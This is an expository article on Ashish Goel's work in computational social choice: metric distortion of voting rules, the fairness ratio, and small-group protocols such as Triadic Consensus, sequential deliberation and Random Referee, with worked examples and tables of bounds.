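# Ashish Goel's research on aggregating preferences and its bearing on AI alignment

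## Metric distortion and Goel's results on voting rules

Social choice theory studies how a group of people with conflicting preferences can reach one decision. Ashish Goel, a computer scientist, works on the branch that treats voting as an approximation problem. He is a professor of Management Science and Engineering at Stanford and directs its Crowdsourced Democracy Team, which works with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab on an online deliberation platform, according to the Stanford course page *Artificial Intelligence and Deliberative Democracy*. His main co-authors in this area are Kamesh Munagala of Duke, Anilesh Krishnaswamy, Reyna Hulett and Mohak Goyal.

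### Social cost and distortion

Most voting procedures ask people to rank the options. The usual reason, given by Shah (2026) in *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441*, is that people find it hard to work out and report exactly how much they value each option. But a ballot that ranks A above B doesn't show whether the voter slightly prefers A or dreads B. Two electorates can therefore submit identical ballots even though the same decision would suit one well and the other badly.

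In 2006 Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein proposed a way to measure this loss. They compared the outcome of a voting rule with the best available outcome, under the least favourable intensities that fit the ballots, and called the ratio distortion. If intensities are unrestricted, the distortion of a deterministic rule has no upper limit. In 2015 Elliot Anshelevich, Onkar Bhardwaj and John Postl added an assumption that makes the problem tractable. In their model every voter and every alternative (an option the group can choose) is a point in a space, and a voter's cost for an alternative is the distance between them. The space can be any in which distances are never negative, are the same in both directions and obey the triangle inequality, which means that a direct route is never longer than a detour. Voters rank the alternatives from nearest to farthest, and a social choice rule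 picks a winner using only these rankings, not the distances.

Write d(v, c) for the distance between voter v and alternative c. The social cost of c is the sum over all voters:

SC(c) = Σ d(v, c)

The metric distortion of a rule f is then the worst case over every set of rankings σ and every system of distances d that could have produced it:

distortion(f) = sup over σ and d of SC(f(σ)) / min SC(c)

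The minimum in the denominator runs over all alternatives, so a distortion of 1 would mean that the rule always finds the best one.

Take two alternatives on a line, W at 0 and X at 1. Fifty voters stand at 0.5, halfway between the two, and vote for W. Fifty more stand at 1, on top of X, and vote for X. W costs each of the middle voters 0.5 and each of the others 1, which comes to 25 + 50 = 75. X costs the middle voters 0.5 each and the others nothing, a total of 25. A rule that picks W from this tied vote incurs three times the necessary cost. (The middle voters are indifferent here only to keep the numbers round. Moving them a hair towards W makes their preference strict and leaves the ratio just under 3.)

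In the mirror image of this example, fifty voters stand at 0 and vote for W, and fifty stand at 0.5 and vote for X. The ballots are the same, but the total distance from the voters is now 25 for W and 75 for X. A deterministic rule picks the same winner whenever it receives the same ballots, so in one of the two cases its winner's total distance is 3 times the optimum. No deterministic rule can therefore guarantee a factor below 3. A conversation between the two camps might reveal which case they are in. A coin toss gives an expected total distance of 50 in both cases, twice the optimum, and any other lottery does worse in one of them, so no randomized rule can guarantee a factor below 2.

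The triangle inequality also limits how bad a majority decision can be. If at least half of the voters prefer W to X, the social cost of W is at most three times that of X. Each of these supporters is at least as far from X as from W, so the distance between W and X is at most twice her distance to X. An opponent's distance to W is at most her distance to X plus the distance between W and X. There are at least as many supporters as opponents, so we can pair each opponent with a different supporter and replace that last distance by twice the supporter's distance to X. Adding up over all voters gives the factor of 3. An alternative that wins all its head-to-head contests is therefore within a factor of 3 of the best, but such an alternative need not exist. If three voters rank the alternatives ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

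### Voting rules and their bounds

Tournament rules use only the results of head-to-head contests between alternatives. Some use just the winner of each contest, and others also use the vote shares. Charikar, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Metric Distortion for Tournament Voting and Beyond* that these rules have a practical advantage, because an organizer can estimate the results by asking random voters to compare pairs of alternatives, without collecting any full rankings.

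The oldest example is the Copeland rule, which Ramon Llull described in the 13th century. It picks the alternative with the most head-to-head wins. A Copeland winner x always belongs to the uncovered set, which means that for every rival z, x either beats z or beats some y that beats z. This property gives the rule a distortion of at most 5. Applying the majority argument twice would give a bound of 3 × 3 = 9, but Goel, Krishnaswamy and Munagala (2017), in *Metric Distortion of Social Choice Rules*, used a tighter chain of inequalities. If x beats y, the cost of x is at most the cost of y plus twice the cost of z. If y beats z, the cost of y is at most three times the cost of z, so the cost of x is at most five times the cost of z. The bound of 5 is exact for Copeland, and no deterministic rule that uses only the winners of the head-to-head contests can improve on it, because such a rule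 cannot distinguish the alternatives in a three-way cycle.

Random dictatorship picks one voter at random and adopts that voter's favourite. Its distortion is 3 − 2/n with n voters, a result that *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) credits to Anshelevich and Postl. The reasoning resembles the majority argument. A voter's favourite is at most twice as far from the best alternative as the voter is, so if voters are close to the best alternative on average, a random voter's favourite will be too.

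Vasilis Gkatzelis, Daniel Halpern and Nisarg Shah proved in 2020 that, with full rankings, a deterministic rule can improve on Copeland and achieve a distortion of 3, the lowest possible for such rules. Fatih Erdem Kizilkaya and David Kempe later found a simpler rule with the same guarantee, Plurality Veto. Each alternative starts with one point per first-choice vote, and voters then take points away from their least favourite alternative among those with points left.

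The table gives the best achievable distortion for each kind of information, or the range it must lie in. Most entries follow the summary in *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (Lin and Wang, 2026).

| Information the rule uses | Deterministic rules | Randomized rules |
|---|---|---|
| Full rankings | 3 | 2.1126 to 2.1248 |
| Head-to-head vote shares | 3.1828 to 3.8284 | 3 |
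| Head-to-head winners only | 5 | 4 |

Both open ranges narrowed in 2026. For deterministic tournament rules that use vote shares, Charikar and colleagues had placed the optimal distortion between 3.1128 and 3.9312. Lin and Wang lowered the upper bound to 1 + 2√2, about 3.8284, with a rule that links two alternatives through a chain of pairwise comparisons, with no additional loss as the chain grows longer. They raised the lower bound to 3.1828 with a computer-assisted construction on 17 alternatives.

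The range for randomized rules narrowed much more. A rule from 2024 had a distortion of 2.753. In August 2026 Fabian Frank and Qilin Ye independently reached 2.5, and Shah then reached 2.1441. In September Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*, proved 2.1248, within 0.013 of the lower bound. Their rule builds on a simple game in which two players each name an alternative and a random voter picks the one she prefers. An equilibrium strategy of this game is a lottery over alternatives, which can serve as a voting rule. In the variants that give lower distortion, one player's alternative must beat several independent draws from the other player's lottery. AI systems did much of this mathematics. Shah obtained all his proofs by guiding GPT-5.6 Sol, and Cai and colleagues credit the main ideas of their analysis to that model and GPT-6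 Astra. The exact optimum is still unknown. *Tree Plurality Veto* (2026), from October, lists a weaker upper bound of 2.1372.

### Ranked Pairs and the limits of tournament rules

When Goel and colleagues wrote in 2017, no deterministic rule was known to have lower distortion than Copeland, and Ranked Pairs was the leading candidate to achieve a distortion of 3. This rule sorts the head-to-head results from the most lopsided to the closest and locks them in one by one, skipping any result that would complete a cycle. The winner is the alternative with no locked-in defeats. Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl had conjectured that the rule's distortion is 3, and had proved this for elections whose head-to-head results contain no cycle through more than four alternatives.

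Goel and colleagues refuted the conjecture with a family of elections in which the distortion approaches 5. One of these elections has 100 voters and 197 alternatives, c1 to c197. Two voters rank the alternatives in numerical order and are at distance 2 from all of them. The other voters are numbered 1 to 98. Voter i ranks the alternatives after c(98+i) first, at distance 1, then c(i+1) to c(98+i), at distance 3, and finally c1 to ci, at distance 5, keeping numerical order within each block.

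Because the rankings are staggered, c1 beats c2 by 99 votes to 1, c2 beats c3 by 99 to 1, and so on down to c197, while no other contest is as lopsided. Ranked Pairs locks in this whole chain first. It then discards c197's 98 to 2 win over c1 because it would close the cycle, so c1 wins the election. The social cost of c1 is 98 × 5 + 2 × 2 = 494, and that of c197 is 98 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 102, a ratio of about 4.84. In larger elections of the same form, the ratio approaches 5.

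The Schulze rule fails on the same elections. It compares alternatives by the strongest chain of victories connecting them, where a chain is as strong as its weakest victory, and it also elects c1. Ranked Pairs and Schulze use more information than Copeland because they depend on the vote shares, but their worst-case distortion is no better. Charikar and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Kempe as a further refutation of the conjecture about Ranked Pairs.

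Goel and colleagues proved that no tournament rule, even a randomized one, can guarantee an expected distortion below 3, whether or not it uses vote shares. They built an election with m + 1 alternatives and 2m voters in which every head-to-head contest is a tie. Half of the voters are at distance 0 from one alternative, c\*, and at distance 2 from all the others, while the remaining voters are at distance 1 from every alternative. The social cost of c\* is therefore m, and that of every other alternative is 3m. Because all the contests are tied, a tournament rule cannot distinguish c\* from the other alternatives, and in the worst case it chooses c\* with probability at most 1/m. The expected distortion is then at least 3 − 2/m, which tends to 3 as m grows.

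In this election, half of the voters rank c\* first, which full ballots would show but pairwise counts do not. Random dictatorship would choose c\* half the time and incur only twice the optimal cost. Counts over triples of alternatives recover some of the missing information. Cai and colleagues showed that a randomized rule using these counts can achieve a distortion of 7/3, and that no rule with the same information can do better.

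In the 2017 paper, Goel and his co-authors also conjectured that some deterministic rule attains a distortion of 3, which the 2020 proof confirmed. They conjectured that some randomized rule attains 2, but Moses Charikar and Prasanna Ramakrishnan, and independently Haripriya Pulyassary and Chaitanya Swamy, disproved this by proving a lower bound above 2. Their third conjecture was that no tournament rule based on vote shares could get below 5. Munagala, one of the co-authors, and Kangning Wang disproved it in 2019 by finding such a rule with a distortion of 2 + √5, about 4.24.

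### The fairness ratio

A low total cost can still leave a few people with high costs. Costs of 1 and 3 have the same total as costs of 2 and 2, though most people would call the even split fairer. Goel and colleagues therefore introduced a stricter measure, the fairness ratio. For each k from 1 to the number of voters, they divide the sum of the k largest individual costs under the chosen alternative by the smallest such sum under any alternative. The fairness ratio is the largest of these quotients, again in the worst case over all distances that fit the ballots. When k equals the number of voters, the quotient compares total costs, as distortion does, and when k = 1 it compares the costs of the worst-off voter under each alternative.

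Their example uses the three-voter cycle described earlier. In one set of distances that fits the ballots, the first alternative is at distances 1, 3 and 2 from the three voters, and the third is at distances 1, 1 and 0. Suppose the rule picks the first alternative. Its largest distance is 3, compared with 1 for the third alternative, a ratio of 3. The two largest distances add up to 5 and 2, a ratio of 2.5, and all three add up to 6 and 2, a ratio of 3. The fairness ratio for these distances is the largest of the three ratios, 3.

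Goel and his co-authors proved that the fairness ratio is at most 5 for Copeland and at most 3 for random dictatorship, the same bounds as for distortion. For a deterministic rule, the guarantee also covers a wide class of ways to combine individual costs, including the maximum and the root of the sum of squares, so a Copeland winner is within a factor of 5 of the best alternative under any of them.

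Random dictatorship has no such guarantee, because its ratio holds only on average over the draw. Suppose 99 voters are located at one alternative and a single voter is at another, a distance of 1 away, and society wants to minimize the square of the total cost. The majority's alternative has a squared cost of 1. Random dictatorship picks the other alternative with a probability of 1 in 100, and that alternative has a squared cost of 99 × 99, so the expected squared cost is 99 times the optimum. This ratio grows without limit as the majority gets larger. Someone who worries about rare, very bad outcomes therefore has a reason to prefer Copeland despite its weaker distortion bound.

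Goel, Hulett and Krishnaswamy (2018), in *Relating Metric Distortion and Fairness of Social Choice Rules*, showed that for any ballots and any alternative, the fairness ratio is at least as large as the distortion and exceeds it by less than 2. Every bound on distortion therefore yields a bound on fairness. The deterministic rules with distortion 3, which researchers found later, have a fairness ratio of at most 5, matching Copeland's guarantee.

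The gap of 2 between distortion and fairness ratio can nearly occur. If all but one voter prefer c1 to c2, the distortion of c1 tends to 1 as the electorate grows. But the lone dissenter may be at distance 3 from c1 while all other distances are 1, so the largest distance from any voter to the winner is three times what it would be under c2. The same construction shows that an alternative has a fairness ratio of at least 3 unless every voter ranks it first. A fairness ratio of 3 is therefore weak evidence against a rule, because any disagreement about the winner is enough to produce it.

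### Comparing costs between people

All of these results depend on adding different people's costs together. Critics object that there is no common unit for measuring one person's disappointment against another's. Goel and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that the comparison makes more sense in some settings than in others, but wrote "we take it for granted". The fairness ratio has the same problem, since finding the k largest costs also requires comparing costs between people.

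Placing all voters in one metric space assumes that their preferences can be measured on a common scale. Shah explains that if each voter has a private scale, one can multiply her numbers by any positive factor without changing her ranking, so ballots alone can't put two people on the same scale. Researchers who work without distances usually impose a common scale, for instance by making each voter's utilities sum to one. Under that convention, the lowest distortion a deterministic rule can guarantee grows with the square of the number of alternatives. A shared metric already provides a common scale, which is what makes the small constant bounds on distortion possible.

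The triangle inequality also excludes some situations, because it implies that the gap between any voter's costs for two alternatives cannot exceed the sum of any other voter's costs for the same two. For example, a road closure might ruin one shopkeeper and barely affect her neighbours. If the neighbours' costs are close to zero whether or not the road closes, no system of distances can represent the shopkeeper's loss. Representing it requires assigning the neighbours large and nearly equal costs under both options. Those costs are then added to both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio, which makes the shopkeeper's loss look smaller.

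Cai and colleagues defend the framework differently, arguing that a rule with low distortion has to do well in every space that fits the ballots, so its guarantee does not depend on any one map of opinion being right. This is a good answer to doubts about the map, but not to doubts about the common unit, which every one of those spaces uses. The counterexample to Ranked Pairs shows how much the common unit can matter. In that election, every alternative except c1 loses some contest by 99 votes to 1, while the worst defeat of c1 is 98 to 2. On the ballots alone c1 is a defensible winner, and the case against it rests on the distances.

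## Protocols that consult two or three people at a time

Suppose a city asks its residents how to halve the budget deficit and receives 10,000 proposals. Nobody can read them all, let alone rank them, and the Copeland rule would need the results of about 50 million head-to-head contests. Goel and Lee (2012), in *Triadic Consensus A Randomized Algorithm for Voting in a Crowd*, proposed splitting the decision into votes among three people at a time. Goel and several co-authors have since developed other small-group protocols, some of which replace the vote with a negotiation.

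Most of these protocols aim for the generalized median, the point with the smallest total distance to all voters' positions. If the group can choose any point in the space, this point has the lowest social cost. On a line it is the ordinary median, and no other point can beat it in a head-to-head vote.

The strongest results hold on median graphs. Here a graph is a network of opinions, and the distance between two opinions is the number of steps on the shortest path between them. In a median graph, for any three opinions, exactly one opinion lies on a shortest path between each pair. Lines, trees and grids are all median graphs. For example, ice cream flavours could form a grid, with sweetness on one axis and fattiness on the other. If three people want the flavours at (0, 0), (4, 1) and (2, 5), their median is (2, 1), the middle value on each axis. Three opinions that are all one step apart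 do not form a median graph, because none of them lies between the other two.

### Triadic Consensus

In Triadic Consensus every voter submits one proposal, so each voter is also an alternative. Goel and Lee describe the procedure as an urn of labelled balls:

1. Put the same number of balls in the urn for each voter, labelled with her name.
2. Draw three balls at random, with replacement, so that the same ball can come up more than once.
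3. Ask each of the three voters to choose between the other two. If a name came up more than once, that voter wins automatically.
4. If someone gets two votes, relabel the drawn balls with her name and return them to the urn.
5. If each gets one vote, remove the balls. (In a second version the three vote again, and lose their balls only after a second tie.)
6. Repeat until only one name remains.

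If the three voters are on a line and vote truthfully, the middle one wins. The other two are each closer to her than to each other, so she gets both their votes, however she votes. Truthful voters can never tie, in any space. A tie would require x to be closer to y than to z, y closer to z than to x, and z closer to x than to y, which is impossible when distances are the same in both directions. A tie therefore shows that someone voted strategically, and the penalty is to remove the balls.

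To see why repeated votes lead towards the median of the whole group, cut the line at any point and colour the balls to its left red and those to its right blue. The middle ball of any three has the colour of at least two of them. If a fraction p of the balls is red, a draw turns a blue ball red with probability 3p²(1 − p) and a red ball blue with probability 3p(1 − p)², so the colour that is ahead tends to gain. With n voters and one ball each, the i-th voter from the left wins with probability

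Pr(i) = C(n − 1, i − 1) / 2ⁿ⁻¹

This is the probability of getting i − 1 heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. The standard deviation of i is about half the square root of n, or 50 places for 10,000 voters.

For a city with 10,000 participants, Goel and Lee give an average of 177 comparisons per person and a 95 percent chance that the winner is among the middle 1 percent of proposals. Both figures are rough. With one ball each, the formula gives a chance of only about 68 percent, and reaching 95 percent takes about four balls each. The 177 is the square of log₂ 10,000 and omits the constant factors in the proven bound. Goel and Lee conjectured that the number of comparisons grows only with log n, which would give about 13. Their simulations fit the conjecture. In these, 6,400 voters on an 80 × 80 grid cast about 7 votes each, and the winners were close to the centre.

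They also argue that an error of this size matters little if the participants are a random sample of a larger population, because even the sample's exact median would miss the population's median by a similar number of places.

A voter can benefit from voting strategically when everyone else votes truthfully. In Goel and Lee's example, four voters at positions 0, 5, 6 and 7 on a line each have one ball in an urn, and the draw picks voters 0, 5 and 7. If all three vote truthfully, voter 0 votes for 5, voter 5 votes for 7, and voter 7 votes for 5. Voter 5 wins, and the urn then holds three balls for 5 and one for 6. But if voter 7 votes for 0, each of the three gets one vote, their balls leave the urn, and voter 6 wins by default, which voter 7 prefers.

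Voter 5 doesn't need her own vote to win, so she can prevent this by giving it to 0. Neither 0 nor 7 then gains by deviating. If 7 also votes for 0, 0 wins and the urn holds three balls for 0 and one for 6, which is much worse for 7. If 0 votes for 7, the result is a tie that leaves only 6, which is farther from 0 than 5 is.

Goel and Lee call such behaviour quasi-truthful because some votes are insincere but the outcome is the same as under truthful voting. They proved that quasi-truthful strategies form a Nash equilibrium on a line, meaning that nobody gains by deviating alone. The proof assumes that each extra unit of distance makes a voter worse off by at least as much as the one before. In the basic version, the middle voter has to work out which neighbour would rather see her win than have all three lose their balls. With a second vote, she can vote for either neighbour and switch if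 there is a tie.

### Triads and pairs

The guarantees from 2012 cover only opinions on a line. *Towards large-scale deliberative decision-making* (Goel and Lee, 2016) extended the approach to every median graph. Each participant starts with one token. Three people, drawn at random according to their tokens, agree on some participant's opinion, which need not be one of their own, and give their tokens to that participant. They decide by majority rule, proposing and voting on alternatives to the current choice until a majority accepts a motion to stop. Median graphs are exactly the graphs in which, for any three people, some opinion beats every other by majority. That opinion is also the generalized median of the three.

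The red and blue argument also applies to median graphs, because a median graph can be cut in two in several ways and the distance between two opinions is the number of cuts that separate them. For every cut, the median of three people is on the side where at least two of them are. Goel and Lee proved that an average on the order of log² n triads per person brings the total distance within a factor of 1 + O(√(log n / n)) of the optimum, with high probability. This factor tends to 1 as the group grows. The result also holds for strategic participants, since truthful bargaining is an equilibrium. On a square grid with an odd number of points per side and nine people at every point, the centre wins with a probability above 99.4 percent, however large the grid.

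Pairs cannot achieve this. Goel and Lee considered protocols in which two people meet at a time and their decision, which may be random, satisfies an axiom called local consistency. It has two parts:

- The decision lies in the convex hull of the two opinions, the smallest set that contains both of them and every shortest path between its own points. On a line this is the stretch between the two people.
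- The decision depends only on how the opinions lie relative to each other. If a distance-preserving map turns one pair's convex hull and opinions into another's, it also turns the first pair's decision into the second's.

On a line, a reflection that swaps the two people leaves the segment between them unchanged, so the second part of the axiom requires their decision to be symmetric around the midpoint. Whether they settle on the midpoint or toss a coin between their positions, the average result is the midpoint. Such meetings therefore never change the group's expected average position, and the final outcome is centred on the mean of the initial opinions, which can be far from the median.

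Goel and Lee's counterexample works for any large odd number of people. With 201 people, 101 are at 0 and one is at each of the points from 1 to 100. The median is 0 and has the optimal total distance, 5,050. The mean is about 25 and has a total distance of about 5,681, or 1.125 times the optimum. A random outcome with the same mean does no better on average, because total distance is a convex function of position. The excess of one eighth remains regardless of how many people take part or how often they meet.

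Pairs do worse with other populations, such as one with 99 people at 0 and one person at 1. The expected average position must stay at 0.01, so position 1 wins with a probability of 1 in 100, as it does under random dictatorship. The expected total distance is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 99 = 1.98, compared with an optimum of 1. With triads, position 1 wins with a probability of 1 in 2⁹⁹. Two people who treat each other as equals cannot tell which of them is the outlier, but in a group of three the other two can outvote her.

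### Sequential deliberation

The 2016 triads need to know other people's positions, and they can only choose opinions that someone already holds. *Sequential Deliberation for Social Choice* (Fain, Goel and colleagues, 2017) presents a protocol without these limits. Its example is a university that asks how to spend millions of dollars on its campus. People's first choices may be a new gym, library or student centre, but two people talking might come up with a package that was on nobody's list, such as new gym equipment, better dining halls and some scholarship money.

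The protocol starts from one voter's favourite alternative. In each round, two randomly chosen voters negotiate with the current outcome as their fallback. If they agree on something else, it becomes the new outcome, and otherwise the fallback stands. Fain and colleagues model the negotiation as Nash bargaining, a standard solution from economics. If the voters' favourites are p and q and the fallback is a, they choose the outcome o that maximizes the Nash product

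(d(p, a) − d(p, o)) × (d(q, a) − d(q, o))

and leaves neither of them worse off than the fallback. Each factor is the amount by which one voter gains.

Two voters have favourites at 2 and 8 on a line, and the fallback is 10. Moving from 10 to 8 brings both voters 2 closer to their favourites, so the product of their gains is 4. Moving to 7 instead brings one voter 3 closer and the other 1 closer, so the product is 3. The best choice is 8, the median of 2, 8 and 10.

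On any median graph, the bargain ends at the median of the two favourites and the fallback. If that median is at distance g from the fallback, moving there gives each voter a gain of g. The median lies on a shortest path between the two favourites, so no other outcome can give the voters a combined gain above 2g. The product of their gains is therefore at most g², which is the product at the median.

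These medians keep the long-run distortion below 1.208. Consider a single cut that separates a minority fraction f of the voters from the rest. If both negotiators come from the same side, the outcome moves to that side or stays there, and if they come from different sides it stays where it was. In the long run, the odds of finding it on the minority side are f² to (1 − f)². The expected number of voters on the opposite side from the outcome then exceeds the minimum by a factor of

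(1 − f) / (f² + (1 − f)²)

This is largest when f is about 0.29, where it equals (1 + √2)/2, or about 1.207. Since distance is a sum over cuts, the same limit applies to the total cost. *Anchored Sequential Deliberation* (Tu and Goel, 2026) showed that this bound is exact, using an example with about 71 percent of voters at one end of a line and 29 percent at the other. The distortion falls below 1.22 within 9 rounds, which involve at most 20 people, whatever the population size.

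This is consistent with the impossibility result for pairs, which covers only decisions that depend on the two people's opinions alone. Here the fallback acts as a third point. Two voters at 2 and 8 settle on 8 if the fallback is 10 and on 2 if it is 0, so their decision is no longer symmetric around the midpoint. In the example with 99 people at 0 and one at 1, the dissenter's position now wins about one time in 10,000 in the long run, and the distortion falls from 1.98 to 1.01. The figure of 1.207 is also consistent with Goel and Lee's proof that pairs cannot do better than 1.125. Unlike with triads, the error does not vanish as the group grows.

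Fain and colleagues compared their protocol with the best possible results for other classes of mechanism on median graphs. A mechanism that always picks some voter's favourite has a distortion of at least 2. This is shown by a star-shaped network in which each of n voters sits at the end of her own arm. The hub, which is nobody's favourite, has a total distance of n, while every favourite has a total distance of 2(n − 1). Allowing a mechanism to choose the median of any three favourites as well lowers the bound to 1.316. A single round of bargaining falls in this class, so later rounds improve the guarantee. The broadest class allows any point on a shortest path between two voters' favourites. It includes sequential deliberation with any number of rounds, and its lower bound is 1.125, so other protocols of this type have little room to improve on 1.207.

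In general metric spaces the guarantee weakens to 3, the same as for random dictatorship. In the example that reaches 3, each pair of voters has its own alternative, which the two of them slightly prefer to the best one and everyone else strongly dislikes. Fain and colleagues consider this space contrived. They proved a bound of 4/3 for one model of public budgets that is not a median graph. In *Low Sample Complexity Participatory Budgeting*, Goyal, Sakshuwong and colleagues (2023) applied a single round of bargaining to budgets that residents vote on. Two random voters negotiate, with a third voter's ballot as the fallback, and the distortion is at most 1.66.

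### Random Referee

Negotiation takes time and goodwill. In *Random Dictators with a Random Referee* (2020), Fain, Goel and colleagues proposed a protocol that needs only three short answers. Two randomly chosen voters each name their favourite alternative, and a third random voter, the referee, picks one of the two.

The purpose is to reduce the risk of a very bad outcome, which Fain and colleagues measure by squared distortion:

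squared distortion = sup E[SC(a)²] / SC(a\*)²

Here a is the random outcome, a\* is the best alternative, and the supremum covers the same cases as in ordinary distortion. Squaring gives more weight to rare but very bad outcomes. In the earlier example with 99 voters at one point and one at another, random dictatorship's expected squared cost was 99 times the optimal squared cost. Random Referee chooses the dissenter's position only if she fills at least two of the three roles, which can happen because voters are drawn with replacement. The probability is about 3 in 10,000, so the ratio falls to about 3.9.

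The general argument is similar. If both proposers are close to the best alternative, so are their favourites, and the referee cannot do much harm. If the referee and one proposer are close to it, the referee has a good option and will reject it only for something even closer to her. A bad outcome therefore requires at least two outliers among the three. Fain and colleagues used this to prove that the squared distortion is at most 21 in any metric space. The Copeland rule, which has a distortion of 5, has a squared distortion of 25 and needs far more information from voters.

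Without the referee's comparison, no such constant is possible. If a rule uses only voters' top k choices, with k fixed, its squared distortion grows at least in proportion to the number of alternatives, even if it includes every voter's choices. When no two voters share any of their top choices, the rule must give some voter's top choices a combined probability of at least 1/n. In the worst case, that voter is far from all the others, who are close together. The total distance from the voters to any of her choices is then about n times the minimum. The square of that ratio is about n², so even a probability of 1/n makes the expected squared ratio grow with n.

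Three is also the smallest number of sampled voters that can keep squared distortion below a constant if no one else takes part. Fain, Fan and Munagala (2020) showed in *Concentration of Distortion* that two voters who only name their favourites and compare them cannot keep it bounded. Two are enough if the whole electorate then votes on their proposals.

Random Referee has a worse proven guarantee for average cost than random dictatorship. Its bound of 21 implies an ordinary distortion of at most √21, or about 4.58, compared with 3 for random dictatorship. But it has a better guarantee against very high costs. The probability of an outcome that costs more than 100 times the optimum is at most 21 in 10,000, whereas a distortion of 3 on its own guarantees only that this probability is at most 3 in 100.

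### Fixed opinions and special spaces

The near-optimal results require the opinion space to be a median graph, and many plausible ones are not. A network with three mutually adjacent opinions is not a median graph, so the results don't cover a choice between three equally different policies. Goel and Lee's simulations give some hope for other spaces. With 6,400 voters on a circle and one at its centre, Triadic Consensus chose the centre in about 30 percent of runs. But they had no proof for such cases, and their equilibrium result for Triadic Consensus covers only a line. *Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation* (2025) gives guarantees for any metric space, using a later model in which small groups compare two alternatives at a time.

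The models also assume that participants learn nothing. Goel and Lee acknowledged in 2016 that political theorists expect deliberation to include a reasoned exchange of information, whereas participants in their model only negotiate. If people change their minds during the discussion, the group should look for the median of the opinions they hold afterward.

Tu and Goel make voters' behaviour slightly more realistic by assuming that people who see the current draft of a decision ask for less change than they really want. Before bargaining, each voter's stance moves a fraction λ of the way towards the current outcome. This anchoring slows the process. Without it, the expected gap between two runs with different starting points at least halves every round, but at λ = 0.8 the guaranteed reduction is only 10 percent. The long-run social cost never rises with λ, and for voters spread evenly along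 a line the distortion falls from about 1.14 towards 1 as λ approaches 1. The worst-case distortion over all populations remains 1.207. These results cover only a line and assume that everyone is equally prone to anchoring. The model describes social pressure rather than persuasion, because the voters' ideal outcomes stay fixed.

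## Small-group deliberation and the limits of voting

No deterministic voting rule can guarantee a distortion below 3, because ballots do not show how much voters care. Goel, Goyal and Munagala proved in *Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation* (ACM Symposium on Theory of Computing, June 2025) that conversations among three or four people can beat the limits on voting in any metric space, provided each group gives more weight to members who care more.

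### Why groups should not name a favourite

Goel, Goyal and Munagala begin with an example in which the obvious design fails. In that design, each group of k people chooses the alternative that suits its members best, and a voting rule then combines the groups' choices. Suppose 1,000 voters meet in every possible group of five. One alternative, c, is at a distance just over 1 from every voter. Each group also has its own alternative, at distance 1 from its five members and 3 from the other 995 voters.

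Every group unanimously chooses its own alternative, so no group chooses c. Whichever alternative wins, its social cost is 5 × 1 + 995 × 3 = 2,990, compared with about 1,000 for c. For any fixed group size, the ratio of these costs tends to 3 as the population grows.

The remedy is to give each group two alternatives and ask which is better. If random groups of five compare c with one of the private favourites, only about 2.5 percent of the groups include any of that favourite's five supporters, so c wins easily. In the full protocol, random groups of k compare every pair of alternatives. W beats X if it wins at least half of the groups, and the Copeland rule picks the overall winner. Plurality Veto is optimal for ordinary ballots but would be a poor replacement for Copeland here, because it always elects somebody's first choice. Even if the groups submitted full rankings, it would elect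 a private favourite.

### Two models of a group's decision

The strength of a voter's preference between W and X is her normalized bias:

B(W, X) = (d(v, W) − d(v, X)) / d(W, X)

The triangle inequality keeps this number between −1 and 1. It is 1 for a voter at X, −1 for a voter at W, and 0 for an indifferent voter.

In the averaging model, a group adds up its members' biases and chooses W if the sum is negative and X if it is positive. This is the same as choosing the alternative with the smaller total distance to the members. The model represents a discussion in which someone with a strong preference can persuade someone who has only a weak preference.

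In the random choice model, strong feelings only improve the odds. If the members who prefer W have a total bias of size A, and those who prefer X have a total bias of size B, the group chooses W with probability A / (A + B). It is as if a single member decides for the group, and people who care more are more likely to be that member because they speak up more.

Suppose two members lean towards W, with biases of −0.2 and −0.3, and a third leans towards X, with a bias of 0.8. W would win a vote among the three. In the averaging model, the biases sum to 0.3, so the group chooses X. In the random choice model, W wins with probability 0.5/1.3, or about 38 percent.

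### From bias to distortion

Suppose W beats X even though X has the lower social cost. Let θ be the highest average bias towards X across the electorate at which W can still win half of the groups. If the distance between W and X is 1, W's average cost per voter is at most θ higher than X's.

X also has a minimum cost. By the triangle inequality, a voter's distances to W and X add up to at least 1. Subtracting her bias, which is the difference between the two distances, shows that twice her distance to X is at least 1 minus her bias. The average distance to X is therefore at least (1 − θ)/2, and

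SC(W) / SC(X) ≤ 1 + 2θ / (1 − θ) = (1 + θ) / (1 − θ)

A Copeland winner either beats the best alternative or beats another alternative that does, so its distortion is at most the square of this factor.

For groups of one, θ is 1/2, which gives the familiar factor of 3 for a majority vote. In the worst case, half the voters are at X and the other half are almost indifferent but lean towards W. In groups of three under the averaging model, W would win only the one group in eight that has no voter at X, because a single voter at X outweighs two nearly indifferent ones.

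To win half of the groups of three, W needs supporters who are more committed. If 50 voters are at X, with a bias of 1, and 50 are at distance 1/4 from W and 3/4 from X, with a bias of −1/2, then two supporters of W exactly balance one supporter of X. If ties go to W, it wins every group in which its supporters are the majority, which is half of the groups. The average bias towards X is 0.25. The total distance is 50 × 1 + 50 × 1/4 = 62.5 for W and 50 × 3/4 = 37.5 for X, a ratio of 5/3.

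A mirror image of this electorate produces the same group decisions with the costs reversed, so no deterministic rule that relies on groups of three can guarantee a factor below 5/3, or about 1.67. Goel, Goyal and Munagala used a global optimization program to show that θ is at most 0.2501 for groups of three. Squaring the resulting factor gives a distortion of at most 2.78 for Copeland. (They first published 2.81, and a newer version of the program improved it.)

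In the table, the lower bounds apply to every deterministic rule that uses the groups' decisions, and the upper bounds are for Copeland.

| Group size | Averaging: lower bound | Averaging: upper bound | Random choice: lower bound | Random choice: upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.414 | 4.414 | 1.82 | 3.35 |
| 3 | 1.67 | 2.78 | 1.51 | 2.31 |
| 4 | not computed | not computed | 1.37 | 1.91 |

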